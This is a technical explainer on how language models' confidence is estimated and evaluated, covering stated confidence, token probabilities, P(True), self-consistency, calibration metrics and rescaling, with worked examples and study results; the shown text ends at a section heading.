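# Asking language models how confident they are: stated confidence, self-detection, GrACE and token probabilities

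## What is a confidence score, and what makes one good?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader can tell little about whether an answer is right from the prose alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists what a system can do with a usable score: decline to answer, check the answer against an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a human expert.

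One way to get a confidence score is to ask the model, which then writes "80%" or "almost certain" as part of its reply. Another is to use the probabilities that the model computed while writing. The two can differ widely for the same answer, and studies have reached different conclusions about which is more reliable, partly because they use different definitions of "reliable".

### How a model produces an answer

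A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" as their example. The model passes these words through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token position. The model then uses the last layer's hidden state for the last token, "for", to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin shrink the vocabulary to four words and give "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5.

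The softmax function turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

In the example, the four exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. They add up to 7.49, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation.

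A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit before the softmax. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. The words keep the same ranking at every temperature.

Token probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and it gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 and "Darwin" 0.35 as the first token. Both lead to the right answer, so treating 0.6 as the model's confidence would suggest a good deal of doubt where there is hardly any. Turning token probabilities into a confidence in an answer takes a further step, and there are several candidates for that step.

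### Three sources of confidence

Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase in which the model states how confident it is. It takes almost no extra computation and works on nearly any task. But the model generates a figure such as "80%" token by token, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process ensures that 80% of such answers are correct. The main worry, raised by Wang and Zhang, is that the number may reflect a style of communication the model learned in training.

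Token confidence (or logit-based confidence) is computed from the token probabilities. The simplest version multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Another, P(True), uses a prompt that asks whether a proposed answer is correct and takes the probability of the word "True". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model has by construction; any other signal has to be elicited or interpreted.

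The remaining source is agreement. Put the same question to the model ten times, with sampling switched on, and count. If seven of the ten runs end in the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. This is self-consistency, and Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

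where $K$ is the number of runs, $a_i$ the answer from run $i$, $\hat{a}$ the most common answer, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score is coarse when $K$ is small: with two runs it can only be 0.5 or 1. It is also expensive for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, because every extra run pays for another full chain. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run.

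Agreement has other weaknesses. When answers are in free prose, researchers usually need a second, smaller model to judge whether two of them mean the same thing. The score also depends on temperature, since near zero all ten runs will be nearly identical and self-consistency will be close to 1 whatever the question. And a model that repeats the same misconception on every run gets the highest possible score.

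### What each source requires

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, sorts methods by how much access to the model they require. With black-box access, the user sees only the text of the replies. Gray-box access adds some internal signals, typically the logarithms of the token probabilities (log-probabilities, or logprobs). White-box access covers everything, including the hidden states and the weights (the numbers set by training). Verbalised confidence and self-consistency need only text, while token confidence needs log-probabilities. Any method that reads hidden states or trains the model further needs the weights, or at least a provider that offers training as a service.

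This matters because providers now give less access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for September 3 announces GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model, without support for them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Reasoning can be turned off in some of the smaller GPT-6 models, but not in Astra. For the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* requires developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from all requests, so users who sample repeatedly can't use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

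Other companies' interfaces have the same gap. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

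Outsiders cannot compute token confidence for several of the strongest models. They can only ask the model how confident it is, sample it repeatedly, or have a different model judge its answers. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained an external model to predict from the text alone whether a reply is correct. Researchers who want to compare stated confidence with token probabilities mostly have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or older commercial ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a result from a model with 20 billion parameters carries over to GPT-6.2.

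### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if its values match success rates, so that, for example, 80% of all answers with confidence 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence (say ten bins, each 0.1 wide), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

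$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower is better and 0 is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting, explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

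Some papers instead report PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. If only answers above some confidence threshold are accepted, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that are accepted. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. An uninformative score has a PR-AUC equal to the model's accuracy, so 0.85 is poor for a model that is right 85% of the time and excellent for one that is right 40% of the time. Some researchers treat the wrong answers as the ones to find, in which case an uninformative score has a PR-AUC equal to the error rate.

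### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.9. Model B gives a confidence of 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right.

Model A's answers all fall in a single bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

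Model B's confidence matches its accuracy in both bins, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.20. Pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

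The table adds two variants, which change the scores and leave the answers alone.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model A, rescaled: 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model B: 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Model B, inflated: 0.95 on five, 0.85 on five | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

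Rescaled Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, calls this the degenerate case. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get an ECE of 0 by attaching that number to every answer. Inflated Model B's ECE is as bad as Model A's was before rescaling, but its scores pick out errors exactly as well as they did before they were inflated.

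The usual fix for bad calibration is rescaling, which replaces each raw score with how often the model was right at that level of confidence on a set of questions with known answers. For inflated Model B, 0.95 becomes 0.8 and 0.85 becomes 0.4, which fixes the calibration as long as future questions resemble the ones in the set. For Model A, every 0.9 becomes 0.6, which brings the ECE down to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. No rescaling can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because all ten have the same raw score and so get the same rescaled score.

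*EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature. This is strictly true when the score is based on two options, such as "yes" and "no", but it can fail when the score is based on the whole vocabulary. Changing the temperature keeps the order of the tokens at one position, but it can change which of two questions gets the higher score, because the top token's probability also depends on how many other tokens are likely and how close their probabilities are to its own.

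The Brier score reflects both properties. *EpiCaR* splits it into three terms, uncertainty plus calibration minus resolution. Uncertainty is accuracy times error rate, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. The calibration term is a penalty for wrong confidence values, and the resolution term lowers the score when those values separate easy cases from hard ones. Model A has a calibration term of 0.3² = 0.09 and a resolution of 0, so its score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Model B has a calibration term of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, so its score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. Because uncertainty depends on accuracy, a more accurate model can have a better Brier score even if its confidence scores are a worse guide to its errors.

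Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the width of the bins. Suppose Model B's scores were swapped, so that the five answers of which four are right got 0.4 and the rest got 0.8. With narrow bins, the ECE would be 0.40. With one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.6, so the ECE would be 0, even though the scores would rank the answers worse than chance.

Model B's AUROC of 0.71 is fairly ordinary for real systems. Del and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Self-consistency needed several runs to match those scores. With eight runs it reached 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71, still a little below stated confidence averaged over the same eight runs. On law questions, however, self-consistency was the better signal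 at every number of runs they compared. On average, an equal mix of the two signals from two runs beat eight runs of either one alone.

### Which metric, and of which signal?

Del and colleagues report AUROC but not calibration, arguing that stated numbers are often on the wrong scale and that agreement scores are too coarse to read as probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the scores match how often the answers are correct. Both have a point, because the better measure depends on who uses the score. An engineer with labelled questions can correct the scale afterwards and should care most about ranking, which AUROC measures. Someone who reads "90% sure" in a chat window can't make that correction and takes the number as it stands, so calibration matters more to them.

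All of these metrics need just two inputs per answer, a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong, and the formulas work the same whatever the confidence is. A statement such as "this model has an ECE of 0.05" is therefore incomplete. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense insist that an evaluation must name the signal it tests, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. (They also count hedging and refusals as a signal, because users read those too.)

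Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. The two researchers looked through public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 but not for later releases. Most of the evidence on how far to trust a model's confidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who choose their own signals, prompts and metrics.

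## How is confidence read from token probabilities?

Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model, sampled at temperature 1, would write exactly that answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, this is the sequence likelihood:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. The product shrinks as answers get longer. A hundred tokens at 0.98 each come to only 0.13. The usual correction is to take the $n$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also called the length-normalised likelihood:

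$$\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Bigr)$$

The hundred-token answer is then back at 0.98.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and writes "It's Paris" in three tokens: "It" (probability 0.20), "'s" (0.90) and "Paris" (0.98). The product of the probabilities is 0.18 and their geometric mean is 0.56. Both are low almost entirely because the model was unsure how to start the sentence. The table adds two other wordings. Its probabilities are invented, and it leaves out the token that ends the answer.

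| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It's Paris | 0.20, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.19, then five at 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The three products add up to 0.96, so at least 96% of samples would name the right city, yet no single product is above 0.75. The product is highest for the shortest answer, while the geometric mean is highest for the longest, because five likely tokens offset the unlikely first one. Both measure how likely one wording is, and a fact's probability is split among all the ways of wording it.

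One remedy is to count different wordings of the same answer together, which measures self-consistency over meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled several answers per question, had a strong language model reduce each to a short form, and used the share of the most common form as the confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token of text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models with further training as assistants were not reliably calibrated in any style.

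The proposed explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning across a set of questions, and that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from it would improve the model's next-token predictions, and long training should have found such an easy gain. But the model can only make that shift if it can predict, before the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. With written reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. The link between calibration and easy gains is a theorem, but the explanation also assumes that training finds those gains.

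### Multiple choice

The wording problem disappears if the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, listing the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on and reading off the probability of each letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including LogiQA, a logic test they found hard, and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

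Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was poorer when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, and much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely. So these models were much less reliable at judging that all the listed options were wrong than at weighing them against one another.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

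### P(True)

Most questions don't come with options. P(True) turns any answer into a two-way choice, as follows:

1. Ask the question and sample an answer.
2. Build a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", ending just before the letter.
3. Read the probabilities of the two letters as the next token, without generating any text.
4. Divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two.

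With logits $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ for the two options, the last step comes to

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T} + e^{\ell_F}} = \sigma(\ell_T - \ell_F), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit gap of 1.5 gives a confidence of 0.82. The formula no longer includes the length of the answer or the number of other ways to phrase it.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated. On arithmetic, for example, almost every answer scored above 0.5. Twenty solved examples made the calibration reasonable but improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks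 with short answers.

Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging others', and answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify. This limits P(True), because it needs to catch errors that were plausible enough for the same model to write.

The same team also trained a score called P(IK), for "I know". They attached an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of 30 sampled answers would be right. Trained on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on missing-word puzzles. Adding the puzzles, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the AUROC on the puzzles to 0.85. Relevant text in the prompt can also raise the score. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) rose from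 18% to 78% after a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Token confidence that is consistently too high or too low can be corrected using questions with known answers. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the logits by a single temperature $T$, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. For example, a logit gap of 3 between two choices gives a confidence of 0.95. At $T = 2.5$, the gap shrinks to 1.2 and the confidence falls to 0.77.

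Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers. It takes a raw score $s$, such as the logit gap in P(True), and computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(a s + b)$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted by logistic regression on answers marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling of a two-way choice is the special case $a = 1/T$, $b = 0$. The extra term $b$ lets Platt scaling move all scores up or down, which temperature can't do: a gap of 0 stays at 0.5 at every temperature.

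If $a$ is positive, the map is increasing, so it keeps the answers in the same order and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

There are two exceptions. One is a negative $a$, which reverses the ranking. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports a fit of $a = -0.30$ for P(True) with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. The ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032, so someone who looked only at the ECE would have missed the reversal.

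The other exception is temperature scaling with more than two options. Suppose the top option on one question has a probability of 0.67 and three others have 0.11 each, while the two options on a second question have 0.55 and 0.45. At $T = 2$ the top probabilities become 0.45 and 0.53, so the second question ranks above the first. In practice the effect seems small. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, found that temperature scaling changed AUROC by at most 0.025 across five models and two tests.

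### What training on human preferences does

Developers turn base models into assistants partly by training them on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

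Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that an RLHF-trained version of their model looked badly miscalibrated. Using a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests, which suggests that the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme. OpenAI similarly reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but clearly less so after the later stages of training.

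Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a calibrated model would split its probability between the two about 70 to 30. Preference training tends to push the split much further towards the preferred reply. This carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is right.

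To correct this, they further trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions labelled with the correct letters. They compared this training with temperature scaling, first on 2,000 held-out questions from the same sources and then on ARC-Challenge, a science test that neither method had been fitted to. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Training | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Training |
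|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Training did better than temperature scaling on all four models when the questions came from the same sources as the training data. On the new test, it did clearly better on two models and slightly worse on the other two, so temperature scaling is still a serious alternative, especially as it takes far less computation. The extra training also raised accuracy slightly. A variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the same sources, but its ECE stayed at 0.09.

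*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to correct an assistant model's confidence without labelled answers, using a base model's confidence. It reports that the small base model Gemma-3-12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. This suggests that the base model kept information that the assistant's scores had lost.

Preference training often harms calibration, but the effect probably depends on the training recipe. Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they picked models with notably poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, partly because its calibration was decent. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite effect in the Qwen3 family, where the post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions at every size and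 on all three confidence measures. Comparing two released models can't show which stage of training was responsible, because they differ by all the stages between them. Anyone who plans to use an assistant's token probabilities should measure calibration on that assistant.

### When a self-check beats likelihood

P(True) requires a second pass through the model, while likelihood is already available from generating the answer. Phalod tested whether the second pass helps, using five open-weight models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. For each question, the model scored the full text of every option in two ways: by the average log-probability per token (the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and by the sum (the logarithm of their product). A softmax over the options turned each set of scores into probabilities, and the top probability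 served as the confidence. The self-check was P(True) for the option with the highest average. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
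| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check was the best signal for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, it did worse than the summed likelihood for all five, and for TinyLlama it was much worse than chance. Phalod suggests that a model can notice an error in its reasoning more easily than a false statement that reads fluently. This is plausible because a model that learned a misconception from its training text will tend to approve it as well as write it. But Phalod presents this as an interpretation, and the two tests differ in many other ways.

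The large gains on ARC-Challenge are also partly due to a weak baseline. Scoring the full text of each option brings back the wording problem that lettered options avoid, and the averaged score picked the right answer only 60% of the time even for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of those errors were probably easy to catch, because the model would not have chosen them in a better format. The summed score is a stronger baseline, though the comparison is not quite like-for-like because the summed score is graded on the answers it selects. If Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the ARC questions on which it was most confident, its error rate would be 12% with the self-check, 15% with the sum and 36% with the average.

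The self-check ranked answers better but was less well calibrated. For the same model on the same test, its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the average and 0.16 for the sum. Its scores would need rescaling before anyone could read them as probabilities.

### Long answers in mathematics

When a model writes out its working, its confidence can be calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer or in the whole response. Ma and colleagues compared the two using five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of word problems: GSM8K (school mathematics), GSMHard (a harder set) and SVAMP.

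The token probabilities of the final answer are a poor measure of confidence when a model works through the problem first. Once the working ends in "= 7", the model is almost certain to write 7 as its answer, whether or not the working is sound. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode was right on 95.8% of GSM8K and 81.0% of GSMHard, with answer-token ECEs of 0.042 and 0.190. These ECEs equal its error rates, as they would if its confidence were 1.0 on every answer.

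Averaging token probabilities over the whole response instead of only the answer tokens lowered the ECE in all 15 pairings of model and dataset with the arithmetic mean, and in 14 with the geometric mean. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it cut the arithmetic mean's ECE from 0.166 to 0.053, which was also lower than the 0.097 for P(True). Over the course of a response, the model's average token probability drifts upwards when the final answer is right and downwards when it is wrong, because of small differences across many tokens rather than a large one at any single token.

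But some of that good calibration is luck. On GSMHard, the same model was right only 35% of the time, and the ECE of the arithmetic mean was 0.457. This implies an average confidence of about 0.8, close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K. The average token probability in fluent mathematical prose seems to stay near 0.8 however hard the problems are, so it matches the accuracy on some datasets and is far from it on others. The geometric mean, which reacts more strongly to a few unlikely tokens, did somewhat better on GSMHard, with an ECE of 0.320.

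Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it takes more compute. It randomly switches off parts of the network, recomputes the probabilities of the answer tokens several times, and uses disagreement between the runs as a measure of doubt. Its ECE for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.152. It needs about five extra passes and a dropout rate tuned to each model and dataset. The researchers also reduced the compute needed for P(True) by adding the True/False question to the end of the original response, so that the model didn't have to process the whole text again. This cut the number of tokens processed for the check by 88% on average, and the ECE was as good as or better than the standard version's in 10 of the 15 pairings.

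Rescaling with labelled examples reduced the ECE in nearly every case, often with as few as 50 examples. Isotonic regression was the most flexible method. It fits any curve that never slopes downwards, so it can create ties between scores but can't reverse their order. On GSMHard it reduced the answer-token ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.622 to 0.064. But when nearly all the raw scores are close to 1, rescaling does little more than replace them with the model's overall accuracy, as it did for Model A.

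That would also explain why the corrections transferred so poorly. A correction fitted to Llama on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, because any reduction in confidence helps on a test where the model is usually wrong. But the correction fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Moving a correction between models could be even worse. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

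## What happens when a model is asked to state its confidence?

A user can ask a model for its confidence by adding one line to the prompt, and almost any current model will reply with a number. Reading confidence from token probabilities instead requires access that several providers no longer give. Early research on stated confidence used GPT-3, which first had to be trained to give these numbers.

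### Training GPT-3 to state a number

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". They chose arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so the model couldn't succeed by copying how people express doubt. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 types of question, split into sub-tasks by number of digits and format.

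The training labels came from GPT-3's own results:

1. Draw 100 random questions from each sub-task in addition and subtraction, and have GPT-3 answer them.
2. Estimate the share of answers in each sub-task that are right.
3. Label every answer in the sub-task with that share, as a whole percentage.

If GPT-3 got 30% of a sub-task right, every answer in that sub-task got the label 30%, even the easy ones. The researchers accepted this flaw because labels were easier to implement than the method they considered more principled, which was to reward the model with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

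After training the model on about 10,000 examples, they tested its stated confidence on two new kinds of question. The confidence was always in GPT-3's original answers. Multi-answer questions have several right answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions. Multiply-divide questions have one right answer and were harder than the training questions. The table gives the Brier scores.

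| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same constant for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated number did best on Multi-answer and worst on Multiply-divide, where it did about as well as the constant. The probability of the answer can be misleadingly low on Multi-answer questions, because the model's probability is split among many right answers. The probability of "True" avoids this problem but still scored poorly, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

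Stated confidence did better largely because its overall level was about right. Judging by the calibration errors in the same experiment, using GPT-3's actual accuracy on Multi-answer as the confidence for every question would have scored about 0.24, only slightly worse than the 0.220 for stated confidence.

Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. GPT-3 also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training labels.

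### Four ways to ask

By 2023, chat assistants would state a confidence without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They asked for confidence in four main ways:

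- A number with the answer. The prompt requests a best guess, as short as possible, and the probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that it is right, with no other words.
- A second question afterwards. The first prompt requests only the guess, and a follow-up requests the probability.
- The Top-K prompt. The model lists its K best guesses with a probability for each, and the software keeps the guess with the highest one.
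- Named classes of likelihood. The model picks a phrase from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the software converts the phrase to a number.

The table shows the results for ChatGPT. The first three columns give the ECE. The last column gives the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers (higher is better). The paper calls this "AUC", but it is not the AUROC, and it also rises with the model's accuracy.

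| Way of asking | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | SciQ: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.744 |
| One guess, number in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.677 |
| Two guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 | 0.766 |
| Four guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.763 |
| Phrase, converted using a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.703 |
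| Phrase, converted using known answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.674 |
| No question: agreement over ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.752 |

Asking the model for more guesses greatly improved calibration on SciQ and TruthfulQA. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. If only one of four guesses can be right, their probabilities should also add up to no more than 1, although the model can still state probabilities that add up to more.

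The last column hardly changes between one guess and four, so the Top-K prompt mostly brought ChatGPT's numbers down to a more realistic level but did not make them much more useful for picking out errors. On SciQ, temperature scaling improved the single-guess numbers nearly as much, reducing their ECE to 0.084. The Top-K prompt is therefore most useful to people who have no labelled questions to use for rescaling.

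Having ChatGPT state its confidence in a second reply, rather than in the same reply as its answer, made its calibration worse on all three tests when it gave one guess. When it gave two guesses, the difference was smaller, and on TriviaQA it disappeared. Tian and colleagues did not establish the cause.

When a model states its confidence by choosing a phrase from a set, the results depend heavily on how the phrases are converted to probabilities. One version used the probabilities that 123 people assigned to each phrase in a survey. The other used the model's own accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. The second version had a much lower ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but it had an advantage over the other prompts because it is a form of rescaling and needs questions with known answers. Without this rescaling, asking for numbers generally worked as well as asking for phrases,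 or better.

### The comparison with sampling

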